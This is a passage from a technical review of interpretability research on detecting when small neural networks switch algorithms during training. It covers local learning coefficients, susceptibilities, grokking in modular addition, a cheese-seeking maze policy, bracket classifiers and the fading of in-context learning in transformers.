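The refined curves also distinguished the development of two induction heads, which the total LLC had shown as a single stage, LM4. The heads had almost identical weight-refined LLCs at the end of training, but one had a much higher LLC when measured on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code. When they disabled it, the model's predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters. The data-refined curves also indicated that this head had developed several thousand steps after the other. The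 effects of disabling each head on in-context learning were consistent with that timing.

The most useful result for detecting a switch is that, during LM3, refined LLCs measured on simple patterns began to fall for multigram heads in the first layer and to rise for heads in the second. Wang and colleagues estimated these LLCs on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple patterns. They reasoned that if heads in the two layers came to encode complicated patterns together, they might have to stop encoding simpler ones.

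This led them to a circuit that nobody had described before. At step 8,500, one of the first-layer heads helped predict the endings of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, such words were no longer among the predictions that depended on it most, and it had become involved in matching brackets and quotation marks. A second-layer head specialised in closing brackets. The researchers disabled the first-layer multigram heads only along the path into this second-layer head, leaving their other roles intact. This made the network worse at closing nested brackets from the point in training when the refined LLC suggested a change. The effect on brackets that weren't nested was small by the end of training.

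A measure that required no description of the circuit helped researchers find a reorganisation inside a language model. They still needed a hypothesis about simple patterns to choose the data, and they used ablations to find out what the heads did. Both the one-layer reference model and the list of head types came from prior knowledge of small transformers. The refined LLC therefore depends more on mechanistic knowledge than the total LLC does, which may be why it located the change more precisely.

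Wang and colleagues also observed one attention head taking over a prediction from another. At step 8,500, a first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By step 50,000, a second-layer head that had apparently played no part in this prediction was making it instead, and the original head only completed words such as "Santiago" and "archipelago". The researchers found this by comparing ablations at the two checkpoints, not by using the refined LLC, so the exact time of the change is unknown. The circuit may also have changed without a change of algorithm, as in the Pythia experiments, since both heads could be storing the same phrase.

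Refined LLCs have the same estimation problems as the total LLC. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the heads' values more than the values themselves. Ablation scores could also distinguish several head types, including one induction head clearly and the other less clearly. Refined LLCs add the most information when researchers track them over time, because heads with similar final values may have reached them in very different ways.

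### Asking which data a component responds to

To compute a refined LLC, a researcher chooses a data set and measures a component on it. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a susceptibility, which measures how the average excess loss from perturbing one head would change if the training data shifted slightly, for example towards code. The susceptibility is closely related to the rate at which the head's refined LLC changes as the data change.

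Nobody has to change the data to compute it. The susceptibility equals minus the covariance of two quantities over the sampled weights. One is the increase in the overall loss when the head's weights move, and the other is the difference between the loss on the new data and the loss on the old. Researchers can even treat a single token as the new data. For example, suppose the sampler visits three settings of a head's weights:

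| Sampled setting | Increase in overall loss | Loss on the token minus overall loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The average product is 0.0267 and the product of the averages is 0.02, so the covariance is 0.0067 and the susceptibility is −0.0067. The changes that damage the head most also make this token hardest to predict, which suggests that the head helps predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". A positive susceptibility suggests that the head pushes against the token, which they call "suppression". Because a head's susceptibilities may be positive on most tokens or negative on most tokens, they subtract its average over all tokens before interpreting them this way.

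They computed susceptibilities for the same 3-million-parameter language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets. By looking for patterns shared across heads and tokens, they separated the induction heads from the multigram heads without telling the method which were which. They also found that some heads suppress repeated phrases, which a list of each head's predictions would not reveal.

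To check a suspected switch, a researcher could compare a head's susceptibilities at two checkpoints. The first-layer head that switched from word endings to brackets should change its response to both kinds of token, even if its refined LLC on ordinary text stays the same. The researcher could then look at the tokens with the biggest changes, without guessing the head's new function in advance. However, susceptibilities describe the response to small changes around one set of weights, and like the LLC, they depend on the sampler settings.

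Lee and colleagues use a similar calculation to ask which training examples matter at each stage. They replace the head's loss with the network's loss on a particular test example, so the covariance measures how giving a training example slightly more weight would affect the loss on that test example. Most methods for measuring this influence assume that it stays fixed during training. Lee and colleagues predicted that it could change sign and peak sharply at a transition, and they observed both effects in a toy model. In language models, they found that changes in influence between tokens lined up with known stages of development. A change of sign could be useful evidence of a switch, because an example that used to help the network on an input now hurts it.

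## Can the learning coefficient tell apart two solutions that score the same?

The fall in the LLC during the regression model's training was hard to interpret because nobody had worked out which algorithm the network used before and after the fall. A cleaner test would compare two solutions that researchers can identify by other means and that score equally well on the data used to estimate the LLC. Three sets of experiments come close to this, using networks that add numbers, find cheese in a maze and check brackets.

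### Grokking seen from the training data alone

Cullen and colleagues ran the test on grokking in networks that learn to add modulo 53. Each network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output weights combine the squares into a score for each of the 53 possible answers. The main experiment used 1,024 hidden neurons and 100 seeds. The networks trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs, about 1,124, with a squared-error loss and slight weight decay.

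During the long delay before the networks generalised, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell, and validation accuracy (accuracy on the held-out pairs) climbed sharply, while training accuracy barely moved. The sampler used only the training pairs, so the fall in the LLC can't simply reflect better answers on the held-out ones. Computing the restricted loss, by contrast, requires both the frequencies of the finished circuit and the held-out pairs. Cullen and colleagues saw similar curves when they varied the modulus, width, learning rate and weight decay.

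The fall in the LLC is better evidence than the rise. In an earlier hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) applied Lau and colleagues' estimator to a one-layer network on a similar task. Cullen and colleagues describe the results as similar to their own. But one reader of the write-up could not find the point on the LLC curve where the network started to generalise. The LLC did climb more steeply around then, but the training loss was also falling, and fitting more of the data usually takes a more complex solution. In Cullen and colleagues' networks the LLC falls after training accuracy has levelled off, so that objection doesn't apply to the fall.

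In their averaged curves, the LLC peaks before validation accuracy jumps, so the peak might serve as an early warning, though nobody can recognise it until the curve has fallen some way. An average over 100 runs also doesn't show whether the peak came first in every run.

Cullen and colleagues also measured the severity of grokking, as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a whole run. For example, a run that spends its first third at 100% training accuracy and 0% validation accuracy, then jumps to 100% validation accuracy, scores 0.33. Larger learning rates gave lower severity and lower LLC peaks. Cullen and colleagues suggest that larger steps steer training away from complex solutions, though they stress that this is an interpretation. Larger steps could also lower severity just by following the same path in fewer epochs, but that would not explain the lower peaks.

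### Curvature followed the same path

Cullen and colleagues tracked the Hessian trace alongside the LLC. For each estimate of the trace, they averaged v·Hv over 100 random vectors v, where H is the Hessian. For example, if H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 4), the vector (1, 1) gives 8 and (1, −1) gives 4, and their average is the trace, 6.

The trace and the LLC both peaked before validation accuracy jumped, then fell together until the end of grokking. After that, the LLC kept falling until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise. Plotting the trace alone would therefore have given the same warning at about the same time.

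The sampler settings may explain part of this agreement. Cullen and colleagues used an nβ of 30 and a pull strength γ of 5. At these values, a quadratic direction of steepness a contributes 30a/(60a + 5) to the estimate, if the sampler has time to spread out fully. For shallow directions this is about 6a. The same direction adds 2a to the trace, so the estimated LLC is close to three times the trace when most directions are shallow. The link breaks for steep directions, because their contribution to the estimate levels off at 1/2 while their contribution to the trace keeps growing. An invented landscape with 1,010 quadratic directions shows how the two measures can come apart:

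| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness of 1,000 shallow directions | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Steepness of 10 steep directions | 1 | 4 |
| Hessian trace | 40 | 90 |
| Estimated LLC | 58 | 33 |
| True LLC | 505 | 505 |

Cullen and colleagues explain the late divergence in a similar way. They think weight decay keeps simplifying the network's representation and also sharpens the directions that still matter. They take the falling LLC estimate to mean the solution has become simpler in the theory's sense. It may have, but the example shows that the estimate can fall when the true LLC hasn't changed.

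In this experiment, the LLC's only advantage over curvature is that it keeps falling after both accuracies have saturated. A detector would be most useful in that period, when the accuracy curves no longer change. But Cullen and colleagues did not examine the networks' internals to see whether the circuit changed during that time, and they describe the learned classifier as unchanged.

Other measures of simplicity also respond to grokking. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. They rounded its weights to four levels, cut the weight matrices into 4-by-4 blocks, and gave a higher score to blocks that short random programs rarely produce. The total score stayed high while the network was memorising, dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and was lowest at step 100,000. This measure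 requires no sampling, but unlike the LLC, it depends on the order in which the computer stores the neurons, which has no effect on what the network computes.

### Two formulas that seem to contradict the result

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC of these networks, and these formulas avoid the problems of sampling. They explain grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising solution with a lower one. But at the sizes in their main experiment, the formulas appear to give the generalising solution the higher LLC.

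For the memorising network, they assume that the hidden layer stays at its random starting values while the output weights fit the training labels. Fitting those weights is ordinary linear regression, so the LLC is half of 53 times the number of linearly independent hidden neurons. They bound that number between 105 and 1,024, which puts the LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100.

For random neurons at this width, the upper end is correct. If a neuron responds to one value of the first number and one value of the second, subtracting the outputs of two neurons that each respond to just one of those values leaves a result that is nonzero only on that pair. Combinations of squares can therefore produce any pattern on the 1,124 training pairs, so 1,024 random neurons are almost certain to be independent.

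In the calculation for the generalising network, all the weights can vary. Each neuron has 106 input weights and 53 output weights, 159 in total. Doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four leaves the network's answers unchanged, so only 158 directions per neuron can affect the loss. Each neuron adds half of that, 79, to the LLC, which gives about 80,900 for 1,024 neurons.

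| Assumption | Weights that can vary | Half that number | LLC from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer frozen (memorising) | 54,272 | 27,136 | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| All weights vary (generalising) | 162,816 | 81,408 | 80,896 |

By these formulas, the generalising solution is about three times as complex as the most complex memorising one. But the memorising figure is in effect a refined LLC for the output layer, while the generalising figure covers the whole network, and each is close to half the number of weights that can vary. A memorising network whose hidden weights could also vary would have a higher LLC than the formula for frozen hidden weights gives. If its neurons had no special relation to one another, the same count of 79 per neuron would apply, and the formulas would not rank the two solutions.

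The count of 79 also assumes that all 161,792 directions are detectable from the data, but this task has too little data for that. The loss depends on 53 outputs for each of 2,809 pairs, or 148,877 numbers in total, and on only about 59,600 for the training pairs alone. For a network that fits its targets exactly and has no special structure, the LLC is half the number of detectable directions, so on the training data it can be at most about 29,800, only slightly above the frozen network's 27,100.

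Cullen and colleagues remark that if a trained network is equivalent to a smaller one with fewer distinct working neurons, the formula should use the smaller number. This could restore the order they expect. The "effective width" would have to be 343 or less for the generalising solution's LLC to fall below 27,136, and 35 or less for it to fall below even the lower bound for memorising. Cullen and colleagues present the 80,900 as a reference value for a network without special structure, and say that trained networks may have a lower LLC.

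Effective width alone leaves out the neurons that have stopped contributing. Suppose a spare neuron has input weights but its 53 output weights are all zero. Moving them away from zero can change the answers, so the neuron can still add up to 26.5 to the LLC. With 343 working neurons, the other 681 could add up to about 18,000. A reader of Panickssery and Vaintrob's post similarly asked how much of their network's degeneracy came from neurons that rarely or never activate.

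Cullen and colleagues' experiments also make a small effective width less likely. After training, the estimated LLC grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, even though networks of every width they tried had generalised. They conclude, plausibly, that a wide network isn't just a narrow one with redundant neurons. But the LLC would also grow linearly if spare neurons each added a fixed amount, and the upper bound for memorising networks is linear in width too. The formulas differ in slope, with 79 per neuron against 26.5 for the memorising bound.

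The sampler can't measure that slope reliably. When Cullen and colleagues changed only γ and the sampler's step size on the same trained network, the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. The sampler also couldn't return the theoretical values at an nβ of 30 while staying near a solution. An estimate of 27,136 would require the sampled weights to have an average loss about 900 above the checkpoint's, but a network that outputs 0 for every input has a loss of only about 0.5. Cullen and colleagues therefore compare only estimates made with the same settings and treat the absolute values as arbitrary. The evidence that generalising lowers the LLC comes from those sampled curves, and the formulas don't settle whether it does.

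### A maze where two policies tie

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Chris Elliott, Einar Urdshals and colleagues ran a test in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. They replaced the loss with the regret, the gap between the average reward a network earns and the most it could earn. They proved that the free energy formula still holds for an idealised Bayesian learner, with an LLC that describes the regret landscape.

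Their network controls a mouse on a grid of 11 by 11 cells. The mouse earns a reward when it reaches the cheese, and the reward shrinks with every step it takes. The cheese is always in the top-left corner in some episodes (40% in one set of runs) and in a random cell in the rest. Training tends to pause at three policies, or ways of choosing moves:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Regret when the cheese is in the corner |
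|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | Above zero, because it wastes moves against the walls |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | Zero |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | Zero |

The phase 2 and phase 3 policies behave differently only when the cheese is outside the corner. In a January 2026 version of the work, Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, and it still rose rapidly at the phase transitions. The phase 2 and phase 3 policies earn the same reward on every one of those episodes, but the LLC can still change between them because the sampler perturbs the weights. One plausible reason for the rise is that a policy that tracks the cheese depends on more of its weights, so more perturbations can send the mouse off course, even when the cheese is in the corner.

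This is the most direct evidence of the three that the LLC can detect a switch that does not show in the score on the same data. But the developers could see the switch, because regret over the full mix of episodes dropped sharply at the same time. The experiment imitates a silent switch by leaving the revealing data out of the measurement, though those data pushed the network to change during training.

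Elliott and colleagues measured 25 networks on the full mix of episodes. The learning coefficient estimates averaged 28 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2 and 329 in phase 3, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. If the spread is roughly normal, a randomly chosen phase 2 network has about a 2% chance of a higher estimate than a randomly chosen phase 3 network. The regrets differ on this mix, so these estimates don't show how large the gap is on corner episodes alone.

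The estimates also drifted down within the later phases, while the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the network finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. To avoid false alarms, a monitor would have to tell this drift apart from a switch.

Sampling takes a lot of compute here because rewards are noisy. Each estimate used five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 mazes per step, or 144 million mazes in total. Regret is also bounded, unlike the usual prediction loss. If the chain strays too far from the checkpoint, it reaches policies that are all about equally bad, and their regret gives no information about the landscape nearby the checkpoint.

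The LLC rises as the policy improves in the maze but falls as the network generalises in grokking, so the direction of a change in the LLC doesn't indicate whether the new solution is better. In the maze, the simpler policy is the worrying one. If training had stopped in phase 2, the developer would have had a mouse that seeks the corner when they wanted one that seeks the cheese, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

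The free energy formula predicts this outcome when all the training episodes have the cheese in the corner, because the two policies then tie on regret and the formula favors the one with the lower LLC. Networks trained on such episodes learn to head for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. This fits the theory, though other accounts of why training favors simple solutions would predict the same.

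### Choosing between two ways to check brackets

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control which of two algorithms a network would learn, rather than watching for a change. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The Nested algorithm checks that every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one, while Equal-Count checks only that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The string ")(" therefore passes Equal-Count but fails Nested. Both algorithms fit the training data perfectly, so you can't tell from the training loss which one a network uses.

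If two algorithms have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC has the lower free energy. Each algorithm's LLC depends on the data, so Wang and Murfet planned to change the training data to raise the LLC of the algorithm they didn't want without changing the other's.

They computed susceptibilities to find out how each training string affects each algorithm's LLC. Suppose there are two types of string. Giving type A one more unit of weight raises the LLC of Equal-Count by 2 and that of Nested by 1, while type B raises them by 1 and 2. To raise Equal-Count's LLC by 1 without changing Nested's, the weights must satisfy

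2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0

where a and b are the changes in weight for the two types. The solution is a = 2/3 and b = −1/3, so type A gets more weight and type B less. With thousands of strings there are many solutions, and Wang and Murfet choose the one that changes the weights least overall. For their networks, this was roughly proportional to the gap between a string's two susceptibilities.

The strings with large gaps were easy to interpret because they were almost nested or had almost equal counts. Wang and Murfet then trained new networks on reweighted data, and the share of networks that learned each algorithm shifted. They used the same approach on the 3-million-parameter language model that Baker and colleagues had studied. The induction circuit formed earlier when they gave more weight to the tokens most closely tied to it, and later or not at all when they gave those tokens less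 weight.

Changing the data and observing a predicted result is stronger evidence than watching two curves move together, but the bracket experiment doesn't establish that the LLC was the cause. Strings that almost satisfy a rule are also hard examples, and giving them more weight may change how quickly gradient descent learns each algorithm. That could alter the outcome even if the posterior plays no part. The argument also assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions the Bayesian posterior favours. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis, though they count their results as evidence for it.

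None of these bracket networks switched algorithms during training, and the method started from two known algorithms. It could still be used indirectly for detection. Someone who suspected a switch between two checkpoints could compute each training string's effect on the LLC at both and look at the strings whose effect changed most. If those strings were near-misses for a particular rule, they would help in choosing out-of-distribution inputs to try, such as ")(", where Nested and Equal-Count give different answers.

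## Which measures notice when a general method gives way to a specialised one?

A network can also develop in the opposite direction to grokking, first learning a general method and later replacing it with one that works only on the examples or tasks in its training data. This is more dangerous for anyone relying on the loss curve, because the specialised method fits the training data at least as well, so the training loss can keep falling while the network gets worse at anything new.

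*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case of a general method giving way to a specialised one, in 12-layer transformers that learned to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight images with their labels, then a ninth to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from the prompt. The labels never changed during training, so it could also store them in its weights. The networks first learned to copy and then lost the ability, while the training loss kept decreasing. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study had stopped the same kind of run after 500,000, before copying had peaked, so the ability looked permanent. A penalty on large weights, which drives the switch to a general method in grokking,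 seemed to stop these networks from losing the ability to copy.

### Two ways to do regression in context

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied the same reversal in the in-context regression problem from the developmental-stage experiments, where both methods have exact formulas. Here each sequence has eight hidden slopes and 16 pairs (x, y). The slopes come from a fixed list of M sets, called tasks, instead of changing freely from one sequence to the next. Carroll and colleagues trained one network for each of 23 values of M between 1 and 32,768, and one more with an unlimited supply of tasks.

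The general method is ridge regression, which estimates the slopes from the examples alone:

estimated slopes = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

X holds the inputs seen so far, one per row, Y holds the outputs, σ² is the noise variance (0.125), and I is the identity matrix. No method does better than this one when the slopes are newly drawn from a normal distribution.

The specialised method is called dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. It compares the examples with every task on the list and averages the stored slopes, giving each task the weight

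exp(−(the task's total squared error on the examples) / 2σ²)

For a finite list, no method has a lower average error on the training data.

Suppose there is one slope instead of eight, and the list contains only the slopes 1.5 and 3. A new sequence has a slope of 2, which is not on the list, and every example is the pair (1, 2):

| Examples seen | Ridge estimate | dMMSE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.57 |
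| 3 | 1.92 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 1.50 |

Ridge approaches the true slope, while dMMSE settles on the nearest stored slope. If the true slope had been 1.5, dMMSE would have done better. After the single example (1, 1.5), it gives 1.50 and ridge gives 1.33.

When the list of stored tasks is long, almost any set of slopes is close to one of them, so the two methods give similar answers and have similar training losses. Switching between them therefore changes the loss less as M grows.

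### The detour through ridge

Carroll and colleagues tested every checkpoint on sequences with fresh slopes, which are out of distribution for every network with a finite list. For M from 16 to 128, the loss first fell towards that of ridge and then rose to that of dMMSE. The loss dipped only partway for M at 6 or 8, and rose only partway at 182 and 256. Networks with 362 or more tasks went to ridge and stayed there.

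The turn came later for longer lists. The out-of-distribution loss was lowest at step 2,570 for M = 16, step 3,300 for M = 46 and step 14,700 for M = 128, in runs of 150,000 steps. (The learning rate was still rising over the first 50,000 steps, so these numbers don't translate directly into amounts of learning.)

Carroll and colleagues also used joint trajectory principal component analysis, which doesn't require knowing in advance that unfamiliar slopes are the inputs that reveal the change. They ran every checkpoint of all 24 networks on the same 512 sequences and recorded its 16 predictions per sequence, giving 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these numbers vary most across checkpoints. All the sequences came from a single task that was in every network's training set, so no input was out of distribution for any network.

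The first direction mostly tracked how far training had progressed. The second aligned with the difference between ridge and dMMSE, although the analysis used neither formula. For small M, the networks moved straight towards dMMSE. As M grew, their paths bent further towards ridge before turning back. Predictions made after only a few examples contributed most to the second direction, as expected, since two reasonable methods agree given enough data.

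The bend is weaker evidence than it looks, because principal component analysis of a random walk also produces smooth curves with bends. Carroll and colleagues trust it only because the out-of-distribution loss turned at about the same time. The two directions accounted for 27.5% of the variation, and the curves looked quite different with only evenly spaced checkpoints. The method also used 24 related runs, whereas someone monitoring a large model usually has one.

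### Measuring the distance to two known rivals

If both methods are known, there is a more direct measure. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared a network's answers with those of the general and the specialised method on the same inputs:

relative distance = ½ × (1 + (distance to general − distance to specialised) / (distance between the two))

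Suppose ridge predicts 2.0 and dMMSE predicts 1.5. A network that predicts 1.9 scores 0.2, and one that predicts 1.6 scores 0.8. A network that predicts 5.0 scores exactly 0, the same as a perfect copy of ridge, so the score means little unless the plain distances show that the network is close to ridge or dMMSE.

Wurgaft and colleagues applied the measure to regression, classification and guessing the mix of balls in an urn, and saw the same switch from the general method to the specialised one in all three. They then modelled the network's answers as a blend of the two methods. The specialised method's share of the blend depends on its advantage in loss, which counts for more as training continues, and on its extra complexity, which they estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each method. With three constants fitted to checkpoints from 11 training runs, the blend predicted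 the answers of regression networks with an average R² of 0.97 (1 would be perfect), without using the networks' weights.

This comes closer to forecasting a switch than anything in the grokking experiments. The model predicts that the time of the switch grows superlinearly with the number of tasks. Most of the observed times matched this prediction, but the last two did not. Making the forecast requires being able to write down both methods and having already trained similar networks to fit the constants.

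### Did the learning coefficient register the switch?

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour by the tradeoff between loss and complexity in the free energy formula, with ridge as the simpler solution and dMMSE as the more accurate one. Their main evidence comes from fully trained networks. Among those that ended near dMMSE, the estimated LLC rose with M and passed that of the ridge network at about the values of M where the detour first appeared. At smaller M, dMMSE is both simpler and more accurate, so a detour through ridge would bring no advantage.

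That comparison does not cover the switch itself. It uses finished networks, each trained on a different list of tasks, and its ridge solution comes from the network trained on unlimited tasks, not from one that learned ridge and then moved away from it. The crossing point is also uncertain. The sampling chains for the smallest values of M had not settled, so those estimates are probably too low. Above M = 32 the LLC of the dMMSE networks stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues found surprising. They suggest that these networks may have learned dMMSE only approximately.

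Carroll and colleagues followed the LLC through training in an appendix, with mixed results. For some of the smaller values of M that produced a detour, the LLC spiked at about the step where the out-of-distribution loss was lowest, as expected for a move from a simple method to a complex one. For larger values of M, the spike was fainter or absent, although the out-of-distribution loss still showed the switch. The LLC also fell late in training in all networks except those with very small M, much as it did in stages LR3 and LR4 of the earlier regression model. For the larger M, the switch happened near or during this fall, which they suggest may have hidden a rise caused by the switch.

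The LLC fell in these runs while the network was moving to the more complex method, so someone watching only one run might have concluded that the network was getting simpler. The LLC did stay above that of the network with unlimited tasks, but seeing this requires a second run.

### One method growing, or two competing?

Carroll and colleagues identified ridge and dMMSE from the networks' answers without looking for the circuits, and they say it is unclear how faithfully the networks implement either formula. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that there may be no second circuit in this task. They trained kernel machines, which adjust only the weights on a fixed set of features and so cannot build circuits. These models also generalised first and memorised later. Their error on the training tasks fell steadily, while their error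 on new tasks fell and then rose.

Suppose the list has only two tasks, with slopes 1 and −1, and let S be the sum of x × y over the examples. The dMMSE estimate is tanh(S/σ²), an S-shaped curve that flattens at 1 and −1. The ridge estimate is S divided by (the sum of x² + σ²), which is close to a straight line in S if the sum of x² varies little between sequences. A learner that fits the straight part of the curve first and the bends later will behave like ridge and then like dMMSE, with no point at which one method replaces the other. Turnbull and Simon show that something similar holds with many slopes: ridge is roughly what remains of dMMSE when only its simplest terms are kept. The higher terms depend on how far the list of tasks departs from a Gaussian distribution.

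They tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, using 256 tasks in every case. When they adjusted the list to remove its first few departures from a bell curve, the network kept generalising throughout training. When they left 30% of one departure, the kurtosis (which describes how heavy the tails are), the network memorised, but later than with an ordinary list. So the account seems to cover transformers too, at least in this one task.

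A measure aimed at circuits could therefore find nothing discrete while the model's answers on new tasks changed completely. The out-of-distribution loss and the relative distance would still show the change, since both depend only on the answers.

### A replacement that shares its parts

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives direct evidence of a change inside the network in the character-labelling task. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, which learned 12,800 classes of character. Each sequence now contains two labelled images and a third, the query, which always belongs to the same class as one of the first two.

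They expected the network to end up with labels stored purely in its weights, but it learned a hybrid. The network does remember which label belongs to which class, but it can give that label only if it appears somewhere in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. They separated the possibilities with four sets of test sequences. Suppose that in training, images of class A always carry the label 24, B carries 25 and C carries 7, and that the query is a new image of class A:

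| Test | Labelled images in the prompt | Answer by copying from the prompt | Answer by the hybrid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | A: 0, B: 1 | 0 | A guess |
| Pure in-weights | B: 25, C: 7 | A guess | A guess |
| Hybrid | B: 24, C: 7 | A guess | 24 |
| Flip | A: 25, B: 24 | 25 | 24 |

The Flip test measures which method dominates. Its score is the share of answers that follow the prompt, so 1 means pure copying and 0 means the pure hybrid method. A score of 0.5 could mean that the two methods are evenly balanced, or that the network uses neither and picks one of the two labels at random, so the Flip score has to be read alongside the in-context and hybrid tests.

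Copying dominated at first. From about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences, both methods were present and the Flip score gradually shifted from copying to the hybrid. By the end, the network scored 98.7% on the hybrid test. The two methods give the same correct answer on ordinary training sequences, so training accuracy could not show which one dominated. Singh and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that the loss kept decreasing through the same change in the larger networks.

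To find where the change took place, they spliced checkpoints together. First they put the second layer and output weights from the end of training into every earlier checkpoint. After the first flat stretch of training, the spliced networks behaved as the originals had at the same moment, copying when the originals copied and using the hybrid method when they did, so changes in the second layer didn't cause the switch. Then they froze the input weights and first layer at one checkpoint and took the rest of the network from later ones. The behaviour stopped changing, which puts the cause in the first half of the network.

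The attention patterns explain why. While the network was copying, first-layer heads at each label attended to the image just before it, so the label's position carried information about that image. The second layer found the label whose image matched the query and copied it, so the two layers formed an induction circuit. Later, the first-layer heads attended to the label itself. Singh and colleagues think these heads then supply a typical image for the label, though they could not verify this directly. The second layer still matches and copies, but it matches the query against different information.

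A progress measure built around the second-layer heads would miss the switch on ordinary training sequences, because those heads attend to the correct label both before and after it. Their attention visibly moves from one label to the other only on the Flip sequences, where the two methods point to different labels. A measure of how much the first layer attends to the preceding token would register the switch on any sequence, but its designer would have to know that the change happens there.

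Splicing can also mislead. If both layers changed how they encode information for each other, a splice could break the network even though its method had not changed. That did not happen here, because the second layer barely changed.

The shared second layer also helps explain why the network learned to copy at all. When Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, the network got stuck on a plateau. When they gave it the second layer of a finished hybrid network, it learned quickly, so parts of the later method were already helping the earlier one. They call this "coopetition" because the two methods compete for the first layer but cooperate through the second.

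Singh and colleagues reproduced this in a small model whose loss multiplies the errors of the two methods, after adding a constant of 0.1 to the copying error. If an unlearned method has an error of 1, perfect copying alone leaves a loss of (0 + 0.1) × 1 = 0.1, and a perfect hybrid leaves none. Another term penalises having both. The model learns copying first because the hybrid part is larger and slower to learn, then replaces copying with the hybrid, which removes the last 0.1 of loss. Without the constant, copying stays. This suggested that copying would last in the real task if it were as accurate as the hybrid, so they showed the query image itself in the prompt instead of another image from its class. With that change, the two-layer network kept copying, and a 12-layer network showed no sign of losing the ability.

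### Separate circuits in a race

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a case where the general and specialised methods use clearly different circuits. Their two-layer transformers read sequences drawn from ten possible states, where each state depends only on the one before. A sequence comes from one of K fixed Markov chains, each defined by a table of transition probabilities. A network can predict the next state by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and recall its stored table.

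When K was between about 94 and 7,000, the network first learned to count and later switched to recall. Counting uses an induction circuit. In recall, the second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages the results into a single vector that identifies the chain. Gibson and colleagues checked this by moving that vector from a sequence of one chain into a sequence of another, and the network then predicted according to the first chain.

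They used measures of attention to track the change. One is how strongly the second layer attends to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Another estimates how many positions a layer attends to, so attention spread evenly over 100 positions counts as 100. When recall replaces counting, the first measure falls and the second rises. They also compared the network's predictions with those of four ideal methods (a cruder and a fuller version of both counting and recall), and the phases found this way matched those from the attention measures.

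The training loss could be used to detect the change in this experiment, but only by comparing it with the lowest loss that counting can reach. The loss dropped steeply to that value, paused there and then declined further. No network can get below that value without memorising, so the moment the loss crossed it marked the start of recall. On the curve alone, the crossing looks like more gradual improvement. This test doesn't work for ordinary text, because nobody knows the best loss that a general method could achieve there.

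Which circuit formed first depended on how fast each one grew. According to Gibson and colleagues, the network weights its circuits by how well they currently predict, and a circuit with a small weight gets a small share of the gradient. If one circuit has 90% of the weight, the other gets only a tenth of the gradient, so an early lead tends to grow. They trained 64 networks at K = 94 that differed only in their seeds. Each network either formed the induction circuit early or had not formed it by the end of its run. Slowing the growth of the induction circuit doubled the threshold of 94, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was reading raised the threshold tenfold.

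Any forecast based only on loss and complexity, including the free energy formula, would be the same for every seed, but here the seeds split into two groups.

The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the network can store and retrieve. Below it, counting survives for a time roughly proportional to (7,000 − K)⁻², so it lasts four times as long at K = 4,000 as at K = 1,000, and 36 times as long at K = 6,000. A network that has used a general method for a long time may therefore still lose it.

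### What each measure had to know

| Measure | What its user needs beforehand | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution loss | Inputs on which the general method should still work | Showed the detour through ridge for M from 16 to 128 |
| Relative distance | Formulas for both methods | Followed the switch, and helped to predict its timing |
| Attention measures | The circuit of at least one method | Separated counting from recall |
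| Flip test | Two sources of an answer that can be made to conflict | Followed the balance while both methods were present |
| Checkpoint splicing | Saved checkpoints and a behavioural test to score them | Placed the change in the first layer |
| Joint trajectory analysis | Several related training runs | Showed the detour, but needed the out-of-distribution loss to confirm it |
| LLC through training | Nothing about the task | Spiked for some values of M and gave no clear sign for others |

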